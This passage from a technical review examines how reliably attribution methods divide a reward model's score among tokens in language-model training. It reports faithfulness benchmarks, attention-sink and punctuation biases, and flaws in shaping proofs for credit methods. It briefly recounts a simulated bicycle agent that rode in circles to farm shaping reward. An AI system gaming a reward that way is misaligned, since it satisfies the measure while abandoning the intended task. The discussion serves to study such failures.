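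A map can depend on the weights, and so pass these checks, but still highlight the wrong pixels. A failed check is not conclusive either, because the results of weight randomisation depend on the task, as *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found. Guided Backprop also passed the modified checks when the images contained several objects and only one of them determined the label. Plain gradient methods have done better on these checks. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method that left the gradients unmodified was sensitive to randomised weights in its image experiments.

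### Planting the right answer

A stronger test needs a model for which the experimenter knows which words matter. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, created such models by planting shortcuts in the training data. They added about 20% more examples to ordinary datasets of film reviews and online comments, and special tokens in the added examples determined the label. In the simplest version, a single token determined the label. In another, that token determined the label only when a second token was also present, and in the third, the order of two tokens determined it.

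They then checked that the classifiers used the shortcuts. On test texts where only the planted tokens predicted the label, the models trained with shortcuts were at least 99.7% accurate, while models trained on the original data scored 50%, no better than guessing. A faithful attribution should therefore rank the planted tokens first.

Some of the most popular methods did poorly at finding even simple shortcuts, while one that critics had dismissed as too simplistic worked very well for BERT, an early transformer. Results also depended on small choices, such as whether to take the gradient of the raw score or the final probability, how to combine the embedding's dimensions into one number, and what to use as the neutral input. In one film review, one gradient method ranked "eastwood" as the most important word in the sentence and another ranked it as the least important, for the same model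 and prediction. The tests used classifiers with planted cues of one or two tokens, so even a method that finds these cues may fail when the evidence is spread over a paragraph.

### A response that makes the same point twice

Bastings and colleagues also discuss saturation, a known weakness of gradients: once a model is sure of its answer, small changes to the input may have almost no effect. The smallest example has two inputs. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be 1 if a response contains a first and a second statement of the same good point, and 0 otherwise, and let the score be

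$$f(x_1, x_2) = \min(1,\; x_1 + x_2)$$

One statement earns the full score and repeating it adds nothing. When both are present, the sum is 2, well past the ceiling, so a slight change in either input has no effect and both gradients are zero. Single deletions give zero as well, since the score stays at 1. The Shapley value, which SCAR uses for this reason, is

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(1,0) - f(0,0)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(1,1) - f(0,1)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}(1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

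and $\phi_2$ is the same. Integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a straight path from a neutral input to the real one, agree. On the way from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the rest, so each input receives one half.

Zero effects cause more harm when a method converts effects into shares of credit. Suppose the response also contains a filler phrase that adds 0.02 to the score. The single-deletion effects are then 0, 0 and 0.02, while the Shapley values are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.02. Dividing each deletion effect by the total, as P2T does within a reasoning step, gives the filler 100% of the step's bonus and the good point nothing. P2T divides only the bonus this way, which limits the harm.

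Saturation in the network's final step doesn't change the shares P2T computes. If the reward is a probability $p$ computed from a raw score by a sigmoid, the sigmoid's slope is $p(1-p)$, which falls from 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ to about 0.01 at $p = 0.99$. This shrinks every token's gradient by the same factor, which cancels in the shares. Saturation deeper in the network can shrink some tokens' gradients more than others, and in that case it changes the shares.

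The Shapley value also differs from the advantage. Suppose a policy that omits the point at first makes it later 90% of the time. Stating it early then raises the expected score by only 0.1 over waiting, and repeating it adds nothing. Giving each statement half the credit reasonably describes how the score depends on the text, but it rewards the repetition even though repeating the point didn't raise the expected score.

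Another option is to attribute the score to groups of statements. Deleting both statements together lowers the score by 1, which correctly shows that the point mattered. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves more generally that standard attributions, which give one number per feature, cannot capture some very simple functions even when there is only one group of correlated features, and that attributions to groups can. For a written response, a person or a program still has to decide which sentences belong together.

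### What the numbers leave open

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) proves a different kind of limit, which applies to methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the change in output from a baseline, and linear if its attributions for a sum of two models are the sums of their separate attributions. The Shapley value has both properties. For a rich enough class of models, any attribution such a method gives to a feature is compatible with any behaviour of the model near the actual input. The same attribution can come from a model whose output rises with the feature or from one whose output falls, so someone who has only the attribution can do no better than guess which.

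For example, suppose a reward model's score depends only on how many examples a response contains. Model A gives 0, 1, 2, 1 and 0 points for zero through four examples, and Model B gives a third of a point per example. A response with three examples scores 1 under both. If the baseline is a response with no examples, completeness requires an attribution of 1 in both models. But a fourth example would lower the score to 0 under A and raise it to 1.33 under B.

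The theorem is compatible with using Shapley values to divide up a score that a response has already received, as SCAR does. But it is a problem for using them to decide what to write next, which policy training does by making tokens with positive credit more likely. Under model A, an attribution of +1 would encourage examples even when a response already had one too many.

### Tests on current language models

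The early experiments used recurrent networks, image classifiers and BERT, while more recent work tests large generators. In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) compared ten methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They replaced the embeddings of the tokens each method ranked most important with zeros and measured how much of the probability of the correct next token remained. If the ranking is right, little should remain. They then kept only the top-ranked tokens, which should preserve most of the probability. The table subtracts the first result from the second, so higher is better.

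| Method | Recalling a fact | Finding an answer in a passage | Judging a film review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Last-layer attention | 19.6 | 60.1 | 11.9 |
| Mean attention | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| Gradient | 10.8 | −3.3 | 0.1 |
| Gradient × input | 8.7 | 29.2 | 1.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |

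Attention clearly beat plain gradients here, which would surprise readers of the 2019 dispute. Last-layer attention, the same kind of weight that ABC uses, did well when the answer was in one place. Rollout, which combines attention across all layers, did worse than last-layer attention on all three tasks.

The result for gradient × input counts against the shortcut behind P2T. Gradient × input linearly estimates the effect of replacing a token's embedding with zeros, which is what the test does. Yet it ranked tokens no better than chance for facts and barely better for film reviews. Removing many tokens at once has a less predictable effect than removing one, which may explain part of the failure. Integrated gradients did much better on passages and reviews, but they need many backward passes instead of one.

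Every existing method was weak on film reviews, where the evidence is spread over many words. Jantsch and colleagues' method did best on all three tasks, and they report the same ordering on five other models. They acknowledge that zeroed embeddings may be unlike anything the model saw in training, so some of the measured effect could come from the unfamiliar input.

The choice of test can also change which method scores best. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, replaced sentences in prompts with an end-of-sequence token, in order of importance, and measured how quickly the model's original output became unlikely. With Llama 3 8B on long question-answering prompts, a simple deletion method scored 0.341 and integrated gradients 0.474, where lower is better. The deletion method had an advantage because it uses the same replacement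 as the test.

Walker and Ewetz tested attribution methods on mathematics problems with irrelevant sentences mixed in, where they knew which sentences the answer needed. They measured the share of those needed sentences that received roughly equal credit. Integrated gradients outscored simple deletion with the 3-billion-parameter Llama (0.551 to 0.237) but scored lower with the 8-billion-parameter model (0.160 to 0.262). A method that works on one model may therefore not work on a larger one from the same family.

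They mainly propose following influence through the text the model writes between the prompt and the answer. This improved all their deletion scores, by 11% on average for two of the datasets and 16% for mathematics. A reward model scores a finished response, so attributing that score to parts of the response leaves out any influence an early sentence had on what the policy wrote later.

### Long inputs

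Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, hid a made-up password in a long, irrelevant text and asked the model to repeat it. Only the instructions, the sentence with the password and the final question should receive credit. The table gives the percentage of credit these parts received with Mistral-7B.

| Method | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Equal credit for every token | 7.2 | 0.7 |
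| Gradient size | 10.2 | 1.2 |
| Gradient × input | 13.6 | 1.8 |
| Shapley estimate | 15.5 | 3.7 |
| AT2, a linear model that learns from attention | 20.4 | 5.6 |
| Attention Bias Optimization, the paper's own method | 45.3 | 15.4 |

On inputs of 10,000 tokens, every earlier method gave more than 94% of the credit to irrelevant text. Even Attention Bias Optimization, which adjusts the attention to each token to make the answer more likely, misplaced about 85%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the methods break down on long inputs. That conclusion is fair when the methods are used to divide a reward, because the same share of the reward would go to the wrong tokens.

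The methods do better when judged on how they rank tokens. AT2 gave the relevant tokens 2.8 times the credit they would get from an equal split at 1,000 tokens, and 7.8 times at 10,000. Most of the credit still goes to irrelevant tokens because there are so many of them, each receiving a little. When Zhang and colleagues removed the lowest-ranked half of the tokens from question-answering prompts, Qwen3-14B kept 79.6% accuracy when tokens were ranked by gradient size and 45.5% with the uninformed baseline. With 90% removed, it kept 41.0% with gradient size, 56.0% with AT2, 65.1% with Zhang and colleagues' own method and 3.6% with the baseline.

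This matches the FlowTracer experiments, where attribution was useful as a rough ranking but not as a set of weights. ABC and SCAR use the attribution values themselves to divide credit across the whole response. P2T does too, but only within one reasoning step, so fewer irrelevant tokens can receive credit.

### How far the findings carry over to reward models

A reward model turns a whole text into one number, as the classifiers in these experiments do, and is usually a large transformer, like the newer generators. The film-review task on Llama may be the closest match, since it requires an overall judgment based on many words, and the existing methods did worst on it. Finding a password is less similar because almost all of the text is meant to be ignored. In a response written to be helpful, far more of the text may affect the score.

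The impossibility results and the example with a repeated point apply to reward models, because they concern functions rather than a particular kind of training. The measured percentages transfer less directly. Deletion is especially uncertain, because its effect depends on what the model treats as missing text. Walker and Ewetz used an end-of-sequence token as neutral filler in generators, yet the end-of-turn marker was the worst of the four null tokens that Wu and colleagues tried with their process reward model. Madsen and colleagues avoid the problem in their own language model, Steerling-8B, by training it on text with masked positions so that it learns what an absent token looks like, which a reward model trained only on complete responses has not learned.

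## Are the errors random, or do they follow surface features of the text?

Faithfulness tests measure how much credit a method misplaces, but most do not record which kinds of token receive it, so random and systematic errors can get the same score. The clearest evidence of a pattern is for attention. It is far higher on punctuation and the first token of a text than those tokens' contribution to the output justifies. There is less evidence on gradients, and their biases differ from model to model.

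### What an attention weight leaves out

In each attention head, the model turns every earlier token into a vector, multiplies the vector by the token's attention weight, and adds up the results. A token's effect on the sum therefore depends on both its attention weight and the length, or norm, of its vector. For example, a token with a weight of 0.6 and a vector of norm 0.1 adds a vector of norm 0.06, while a token with a weight of 0.1 and a vector of norm 2 adds one of norm 0.2, which is more than three times as long despite having a sixth of the weight.

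Direction matters too, because vectors that point in opposite directions cancel. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, combine weight, norm and direction in one measure. Let $\alpha_{ij}$ be the attention that token $i$ pays to token $j$, $\tilde v_j$ the vector of token $j$, and $o_i$ the resulting sum. The contribution weight is

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\langle o_i,\ \alpha_{ij}\tilde v_j\rangle}{\lVert o_i\rVert^2} = \alpha_{ij}\,\frac{\lVert \tilde v_j\rVert}{\lVert o_i\rVert}\,\cos(o_i, \tilde v_j)$$

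This is token $j$'s share of the output, measured along the output's direction. Contribution weights also sum to one, but they can be negative when a token's contribution points against the output's direction.

If norms and angles varied at random, attention would be a noisy but unbiased measure of contribution, and for most positions it roughly is. In Llama-3.1-8B, attention alone explains 45% of the variation in contribution among tokens after the first, and attention multiplied by the cosine explains 83%. When the first token is included, attention alone explains only 5.5%.

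### The first token

Language models direct much of their attention to the first token of a text, even when it carries almost no meaning. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. Averaged over the layers, heads and positions of Llama-3.1-8B, the first token receives 70.8% of the attention and makes 14.2% of the contribution. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama, the figures are 63.2% and 24.3%. Cunningham and Muça Cirone print the same numbers for the 3-billion-parameter model as for the 8-billion one, so one of those rows may be a copying error. If contribution is the right standard, the gap of 57 percentage points in the 8-billion model is a systematic error, because it is always on the same position.

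To test that standard, Cunningham and Muça Cirone ranked the tokens in each layer by attention or by contribution, set the vectors of the highest or lowest ranked tokens to zero, and measured how much worse the model predicted text. They used four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and two datasets. Contribution weights ranked the tokens better throughout, since removing their top tokens hurt prediction more than removing the top tokens by attention, and removing their bottom tokens hurt it less. Ranking by attention multiplied by the norm alone gave results between the two.

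The main tests protected the sinks from removal. When Cunningham and Muça Cirone dropped that protection, removing the tokens with the most attention made the models collapse immediately, so the sink has some function. Its vector points slightly away from those of the other tokens, with an average cosine of about −0.2, and shrinking that vector made predictions steadily worse. They conclude that the sink cancels the combined pull of many small attention weights on uninformative tokens.

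This complicates the claim that attention on a sink is an error. Zeroing the sink's vector shows that the model depends on having something in that position, but not that the output depends on which word is there. The policy chooses only the word, so a method that credits the first word for the effect of its position measures a real effect, but one that should not count as credit for choosing that word.

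Attention Based Credit (ABC) avoids the largest sink because it keeps only the weights on the response, and the first token of the sequence belongs to the prompt. But a smaller sink forms where the response begins, and Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) had to correct for it in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*. Their method, AttentionPO, builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. DPO trains the policy to make the preferred response in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one, counting every token equally. To weight tokens unequally, AttentionPO asks the model which response is better and reads the last layer's attention from the one-token verdict to each token of the two responses, averaged over the heads and over both orders of presentation. This is nearly the same measurement as ABC's, with a verdict in place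 of a score.

The first token of a response received 12.55% of the weight in a Llama-3-8B model fine-tuned on conversations, and 8.25% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Responses averaged about 250 tokens in the first dataset and 360 in the second, so the first token received roughly thirty times an equal share. Huang and colleagues inspected the data and found that these tokens usually belonged to unimportant opening phrases. They reset the first token's weight to an equal share and scaled up the rest. The second and third tokens, with 3.35% and 2.55% in the first model, remained several times above an equal share after the reset.

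Huang and colleagues also trained the Instruct model with the sink left in. In the table, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard are percentages of comparisons won against versions of GPT-4, and MT-Bench is a score out of 10.

| Token weights | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (DPO) | 49.02 | 44.72 | 6.73 | 53.98 |
| Attention, first token reset | 60.77 | 58.29 | 7.19 | 52.06 |
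| Attention, sink left in | 61.14 | 57.27 | 6.93 | 51.64 |

They write that leaving the sink in is worse on every benchmark, but their table shows a slightly higher length-controlled win rate when it is left in. The other results are slightly better with the reset. Nearly all of the AlpacaEval gain over DPO remains without the reset, perhaps because the sink lowers all other tokens' weights in proportion and so doesn't change their ranking.

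### Do "Yes", "True" and "Neutral" deserve their weight?

After the reset, the tokens with the highest average weights in the first model included "True", "Neutral", "False", "No" and "Yes". "True" and "Neutral" each held about 12% of the weight of the responses they appeared in. Huang and colleagues counted seven words of judgment among the top ten tokens in both preferred and rejected responses. The Instruct model's list also contained pieces of negations, such as "doesn" from "doesn't".

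These may be the right words to weight. Labels such as "Neutral" and "Positive" suggest that some prompts asked for a classification, where the label is the answer, and a negation can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Both lists contain the same words, which is consistent with correct weighting because the weights measure importance, and a wrong "Yes" matters as much as a correct one.

But short responses would put the same words at the top even if attention contained no information. The weights in a response sum to one, so each token of a two-token answer gets 0.5 on average. Suppose "Neutral" appears in a two-token answer 20% of the time and in a 300-token answer otherwise. Equal weights would then give it an average of 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.003, or about 0.10, close to the 0.12 that Huang and colleagues report. The reset also skips responses of fewer than five tokens, so a one-word answer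 keeps any weight it gained as an attention sink. A model about to give a verdict may also attend to words that look like verdicts.

The averages cannot distinguish between these explanations, so the list is weak evidence of a systematic error. Dividing each weight by what an equal split would give in the same response would remove the effect of length. Replacing "Yes" with "No" and checking whether the verdict changes would show whether the judge relied on the word.

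### Punctuation and common words

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) compared attention weights with vector norms (lengths) in BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia. Commas, full stops and the special markers that BERT adds to its input received very large attention weights but contributed little. Within these groups, tokens that received more attention tended to have shorter vectors. The rank correlation between attention weight and vector length was −0.69 for the marker that separates passages, −0.34 for the marker at the start and −0.25 for commas and full stops, but only −0.06 for all other tokens.

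Kobayashi and colleagues found a similar pattern for common words. They ranked words from most to least frequent, and this rank correlated at 0.75 with the vector norm but only 0.06 with the attention weight. Without punctuation and special markers, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.28. BERT therefore reduces the influence of common words mainly by giving them short vectors, and attention weights don't reflect most of that reduction. The error on an ordinary word is moderate, since the norms in a typical head vary by about 22% around their average.

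Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, reached a similar result by another route. If two tokens have identical vectors, moving 0.1 of attention from one to the other leaves the output unchanged. More generally, when a text has more tokens than the vectors have dimensions, some changes to the attention weights must cancel out completely. Write $A$ for the matrix of attention weights, $V$ for the matrix whose rows are the token vectors, and $P(A)$ for the part of $A$ that $V$ cancels. Effective attention is what remains:

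$$A^{\perp} = A - P(A), \qquad A V = A^{\perp} V$$

Sun and Marasović fine-tuned BERT on five tasks and sorted the attention matrices into types. In one type, which shows vertical stripes, many tokens attend to the same token, usually a special marker. Switching to effective attention reduced the share of this type from 31.8% to 13.0% on a paraphrase task and from 27.9% to 5.1% on a question-answering task. In the final layer, weight moved from the separator and punctuation to nouns, pronouns and verbs, except in sentiment classification, where the separator stayed dominant.

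The two studies disagree about the marker at the start of BERT's input. Kobayashi and colleagues found that it contributed little, but Sun and Marasović found that it kept its weight under effective attention. The size of an error therefore depends on the standard used to measure it, even for the same model and token.

Vectors in Llama-3-8B's heads have 128 dimensions, so in a response of a few hundred tokens, part of any attention pattern must cancel out. It is unknown whether that part falls on punctuation in a reward model. In a film review from Cao and colleagues, ABC put a large share of the reward on the closing full stop, which fits the BERT results but is a single example. Full stops may also matter more in models that read from left to right, since Dong and colleagues interpret them as places where such a model gathers information from earlier text.

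Tokenisation can create similar patterns even when the attribution is correct. *Expected Reasoning-Step Return Unifies On-Policy Learning from Rewards and Teachers* (2026) points out that "but" has several tokens, depending on capitals, spaces and attached punctuation. A reasoning step that raises the expected reward by 0.2 receives 0.2 in credit however the tokeniser splits it, but that credit may go to one token or be divided between two. A study that compares average credit across tokens has to separate this effect from misattribution.

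### Tokens just before

Attention records one step of influence, from earlier tokens directly to a later one. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, measured how far back this direct influence reaches in models that answer questions about images. Their one-step measure, which resembles a contribution weight, assigned 22% of the credit for each generated token to the token immediately before it and 58% to the previous 20 tokens. An existing method, Information Flow Routes, assigned 17% and 53%.

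Crediting nearby words is not necessarily wrong as a measure of direct influence, since they do help predict the next word. But it mismeasures total influence, because an early token can act through the tokens after it. In one example, a model answered a question using an officer's cap in a photograph. The cap ranked 164th of 176 image patches by direct credit, but second when Yuan and colleagues added up every chain of influence from the cap through the model's written reasoning.

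Their method, VTRACE, calculates that total in one step. Let $\widehat W$ contain the direct credits, scaled so that the largest is 1, and let $\gamma$ set how much longer chains count. With $T$ tokens in the sequence, the total credit is

$$R = \sum_{\tau=1}^{T-1} \gamma^\tau \widehat W^\tau = (I - \gamma\widehat W)^{-1} - I$$

Each power of $\widehat W$ covers chains of one length. When all chains were included, the immediately preceding token kept 5% of the credit, and 75% went to tokens more than 20 positions back. The image's share of the credit for the answer rose from 0.7% to 8.5%.

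Yuan and colleagues then removed image and question tokens in order of credit and measured how quickly the original response became unlikely. Total credit scored 0.187 and direct credit scored 0.273, where lower is better, so direct credit undervalues early evidence. But the test kept the generated response fixed, while a reward method has to divide credit within the response.

Adding up chains can also overcorrect. Suppose every direct credit equals $w$ and $\gamma = 1$, the default. Many more chains lead to a distant token than to a near one, and a token $d$ places back receives

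$$w(1+w)^{d-1}$$

With $w = 0.01$, a token 100 places back gets 2.7 times as much credit as the nearest one, although both have the same direct influence. Some of the shift in credit from recent to early tokens may therefore come from counting chains of indirect influence.

A reward model's score comes from its final token, so a one-step measure such as ABC's could also favour the end of a response. Nobody seems to have measured this. Yuan and colleagues used VTRACE to choose response tokens for extra credit in GRPO, which raised Qwen3-VL-4B's average score on eight benchmarks from 63.99% to 65.27%. They did not compare it with training on one-step credit, so their result doesn't show that removing the bias toward recent tokens caused the gain.

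### Gradients and the random seed

*Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) looks for two kinds of bias in gradient methods: position bias, where credit favours certain places in the text, and lexical bias, where it favours certain words or symbols. Integrated gradients seemed to spread credit more evenly across positions than plain gradients did, but gave more credit to full stops than to commas. A newer model was not necessarily less biased, and in some cases one kind of bias rose as the other fell.

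The biases depended on the attribution method, the type of model and the random seed. A bias that varies randomly with the seed might average out over many reward models, but a training run normally uses only one. If that model's gradients happen to favour full stops, they may do so in millions of responses, which would make the bias systematic for the policy being trained.

### Large changes on "But" and "Wait"

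The most detailed count of which tokens receive large credit values comes from likelihood shifts, which involve neither attention nor gradients. Some training methods have the policy recompute the probability of each token in its own response given extra information, such as the correct answer, and use the change as a guide to that token's credit. *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (He, Wu and Wang, 2026) tested whether these changes reflect the extra information.

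They took 400 responses, four to each of 100 mathematics problems, and scored every token again under two prompts. One prompt stated that the final answer was correct and praised the reasoning as brilliant and flawless. The other stated that the answer was wrong and called the reasoning a complete failure. With $x$ the problem, $c$ the added prompt and $y_i$ the $i$th token, the shift is

$$z_i^{c} = \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, c, y_{<i}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

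If the shifts reflected the verdict, tokens should move in opposite directions depending on whether the model was told that the solution was right or wrong. Between 82.4% and 84.7% of tokens, depending on the model, shifted by less than 0.05 under both prompts. Another 8.2% to 10.4% shifted by more than that under both, and 91.4% to 95.8% of these moved in the same direction under both prompts, so the two verdicts had much the same effect.

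He and colleagues list the tokens with the most large and near-zero shifts. Raw counts can mislead, because a common token may appear high on every list. Their counts for the praising prompt can be turned into rates:

| Token | Shifts larger than 0.1 | Shifts smaller than 0.01 | Large shifts as a share of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| "But" | 6,242 | 10,247 | 38% |
| "So" | 6,888 | 12,780 | 35% |
| "The" | 12,980 | 66,152 | 16% |
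| Full stop or decimal point | 13,227 | 90,080 | 13% |
| Comma | 7,528 | 168,425 | 4% |
| "=" | 2,245 | 90,223 | 2% |
| "1" | 1,591 | 152,042 | 1% |

The share is at least 28% for "Wait" and 32% for "Therefore". The size of the shift is therefore strongly related to surface form. "But" is more than thirty times as likely as "1" to be in the large-shift group. He and colleagues note that full stops with large shifts usually end sentences, while those with near-zero shifts are usually decimal points.

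How predictable each token is probably explains much of this pattern. A digit copied from the line above may already have a probability of 99.9%, so its log-probability can rise by only about 0.001. "But" could often have been "So" or "Wait", so its log-probability has more room to change. Any method that treats a large shift as a sign of importance will therefore still favour connectives.

Large shifts on connectives are not necessarily mistakes, because "Wait" can begin a correction that rescues the solution. The directions of the shifts are harder to defend, because a token's credit should not increase both because the response is right and because it is wrong.

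The extreme wording of the prompts did not cause the result. He et al. repeated the test on Qwen3-1.7B with three milder pairs of prompts, this time looking at the probabilities of all possible tokens, not just those the model wrote. The percentages are shares of the changes that were significant under the positive prompt, and the rest of these changes were significant only under that prompt.

| Pair of prompts | Same direction | Opposite direction |
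|---|---|---|
| Strong praise or condemnation | 77.2–79.1% | 13.2–15.3% |
| Brief statement that the solution is right or wrong | 88.9–92.2% | 4.9–5.8% |
| Correct answer labelled right or wrong | 72.2–76.3% | 10.5–13.6% |
| Correct or incorrect worked solution | 63.7–65.3% | 19.1–21.2% |

Worked solutions contain the most information about the problem and produced the most reversals, though still a minority.

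Both prompts in each pair also add text that the original run lacked, and any added text may change the style the model expects. Comparing the two prompted runs directly would cancel that shared effect. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) proposes a similar comparison, rereading the response in two contexts that differ only in the information behind one reward, such as a database error message. Most of that reward's credit goes to the tokens whose predictions differ most between the contexts. In the paper's example, a database query uses a wrong column name, and the penalty falls mainly on that name and the other selected columns. This method avoids shared shifts, but its measure still has no sign, and predictions for uncertain tokens may still change most.

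He and colleagues used their finding to reduce credit instead of adding it. Their method, Counterfactual Sensitivity Credit Reallocation or CSCR, takes the larger of the two shifts in size, $s = \max(|z^{\text{pos}}|, |z^{\text{neg}}|)$, and leaves tokens with $s$ below 0.05 alone. Above that, the weight is

$$w = 1 - 0.2\,\bigl(1 - e^{-10(s - 0.05)}\bigr)$$

so no token loses more than 20% of its weight before CSCR rescales the response to keep the average at 1. The sign of the GRPO advantage never changes. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, GRPO reached 49.0% with Qwen3-1.7B and CSCR reached 53.7%. With Qwen3-4B, the averages were 71.2% and 73.3%. CSCR was best on every benchmark, also against five methods that train on the policy's shifted predictions.

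The ablations only partly support the diagnosis. When He and colleagues let the direction of the largest shifts override the sign of the advantage, the sign flipped for only 1.5% to 5% of tokens, yet training collapsed within about 30 updates. The policy ended up repeating words such as "the" and "but", which had received positive shifts much more often than negative ones. This is strong evidence against using the direction of the shifts as credit.

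It is less clear that sensitive tokens deserve less credit. Increasing their weight by up to 20% also beat GRPO, but by less than reducing it did. Larger reductions, of up to 50% or 100%, made training collapse. Neither ablation applies the same weight changes to random tokens, so some of the gain may come from unequal weights in general, as it did in Li, Dong and colleagues' experiments with random boosts.

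### No direct measurement in a reward model

No published study seems to regress attribution error on surface features in a reward model used to train a policy. The closest evidence comes from a language model acting as a judge, BERT, ordinary text generators, and models that answer questions about images.

This evidence suggests that ABC and similar methods give too much credit to the first token of a response, where AttentionPO found a large excess using almost the same measurement. They may also give too much credit to punctuation and common words, but this is less certain because the evidence comes from BERT, which was trained differently and reads in both directions. The idea that they give too much credit to the last words of a response is a guess based on how other models behave. None of these studies gives a number that could be applied to a particular reward model.

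For P2T, a lexical or position bias is likely enough to be worth checking, but we can't predict its direction from other models. The bias may also change with the null token that Wu and colleagues use as the reference. SCAR and RED use neither attention nor gradients, and the findings about sinks, norms and likelihood shifts give no evidence about whether their errors are random or follow surface features.

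## If the total reward is unchanged, can misplaced credit still change what is learned?

Misplaced credit can change what is learned even when the total reward is unchanged. Chan and colleagues, who designed ABC, and Cao and colleagues, who designed SCAR, argue that dividing a reward among tokens is safe as long as the shares add up to the original total, because the best policy stays the same. The best policy does stay the same, but training adjusts the probability of one token at a time rather than comparing whole policies, and the credit it uses for this can leave out part of the total.

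### The case for safety

People who train agents often add small rewards along the way to guide learning. This practice, called reward shaping, can go wrong. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) recounts how a simulated bicycle rider that received extra reward for moving toward a goal learned to ride in circles and collect the reward on every lap.

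Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that one form of shaping avoids this. Give every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and pay the agent the change in potential at each step:

$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

When the discount $\gamma$ is 1, the extra rewards in an episode add up to the final potential minus the starting potential, so returning to the starting state earns nothing extra overall. If the final potential is always zero, every policy gains or loses the same amount from a given start, and the ranking of policies doesn't change. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, no other form of shaping is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends their result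 to the full set of reward changes that preserve a task's optimal policies.

Chan and colleagues apply the theorem to ABC in their Proposition 3.1. As the potential, they take the finished response's reward $R$ times the total attention on the tokens written so far. With $s_t$ as the text before token $t$ and $\alpha_i$ as the attention weight on token $i$, this is

$$\Phi(s_t) = R \sum_{i<t} \alpha_i$$

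Adding token $t$ raises the sum by $\alpha_t$, so the potential changes by $\alpha_t R$, the reward ABC gives that token. They conclude that ABC has "no downside" for finding a policy that maximises reward.

Cao and colleagues make the same claim for SCAR in their Theorem 3.1 and cite the same theory, but they never specify a potential. Their proof uses the fact that Shapley values add up to the full score, so each response's total reward is unchanged. Each policy's expected total is therefore unchanged too, and the same policies are best under both rewards.

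### A potential that depends on the future

A potential has to be a function of the state, which for a language model is the text so far. The potential in Proposition 3.1 does not meet this requirement because it depends on $R$ and the attention weights, which are not known until the response ends, and the same half-written response can end well or badly. Chan and colleagues note that the ending is fixed under greedy decoding, where the model always picks its most likely token, and that an expectation can be used instead when the model samples.

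Neither option repairs the proof. Under greedy decoding, any token other than the most likely one leads to a different finished response, so $R$ is different before and after that token, and the change in potential is no longer $\alpha_t R$. With the expectation, the potential is $\Phi(s_t) = \mathbb{E}[R\sum_{i<t}\alpha_i \mid s_t]$, and its change when token $t$ arrives is

$$\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t) = \mathbb{E}[\alpha_t R \mid s_{t+1}] + \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[R\textstyle\sum_{i<t}\alpha_i \mid s_{t+1}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[R\textstyle\sum_{i<t}\alpha_i \mid s_t\big]\Big)$$

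The first term is the reward that ABC is expected to give the new token. The part in large brackets is how much the new token changes the expected rewards of the tokens before it. A true potential would include this amount in the new token's reward, but ABC leaves it out. The amount is rarely zero because attention weights have a fixed sum, so a token that receives a lot of attention reduces the weights on earlier tokens.

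### What the reward-to-go leaves out

ABC and SCAR do not change any policy's expected total reward, apart from constant factors in ABC, so the best policy stays the same. Misplaced credit can still cause problems in the update.

Redistributing reward among tokens has no effect if every token is credited with the response's total reward, which is a valid way to compute the policy gradient. PPO instead credits each token with its reward-to-go, the sum of the rewards from that token onward, and trains its value function to predict this sum. Leaving out earlier rewards is normally harmless because a token can't change rewards already received. But ABC and SCAR calculate the early tokens' rewards after the response is finished, so a later token can change them.

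Write $r_k$ for the reward on token $k$ and $g_t$ for the gradient of token $t$'s log-probability. The reward-to-go is $R - \sum_{k<t} r_k$, and the average update is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k\ge t} r_k\, g_t \,\Big|\, s_t\Big] = \mathbb{E}[R\,g_t \mid s_t] - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k<t} r_k\, g_t \,\Big|\, s_t\Big]$$

The first term on the right is the correct update. The second is zero if the earlier rewards don't depend on the choice of token $t$, for the same reason that subtracting a baseline adds no bias. Otherwise, the update is biased.

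Suppose a policy has written nine tokens and can end with a full stop or an exclamation mark. The reward model scores the response 1 either way. A full stop gets an attention weight of 0.5, while an exclamation mark gets 0.1, the same as every other token.

| | Full stop | Exclamation mark |
|---|---|---|
| Reward on the first nine tokens | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Reward-to-go of the last token | 0.5 | 0.1 |
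| Total | 1 | 1 |

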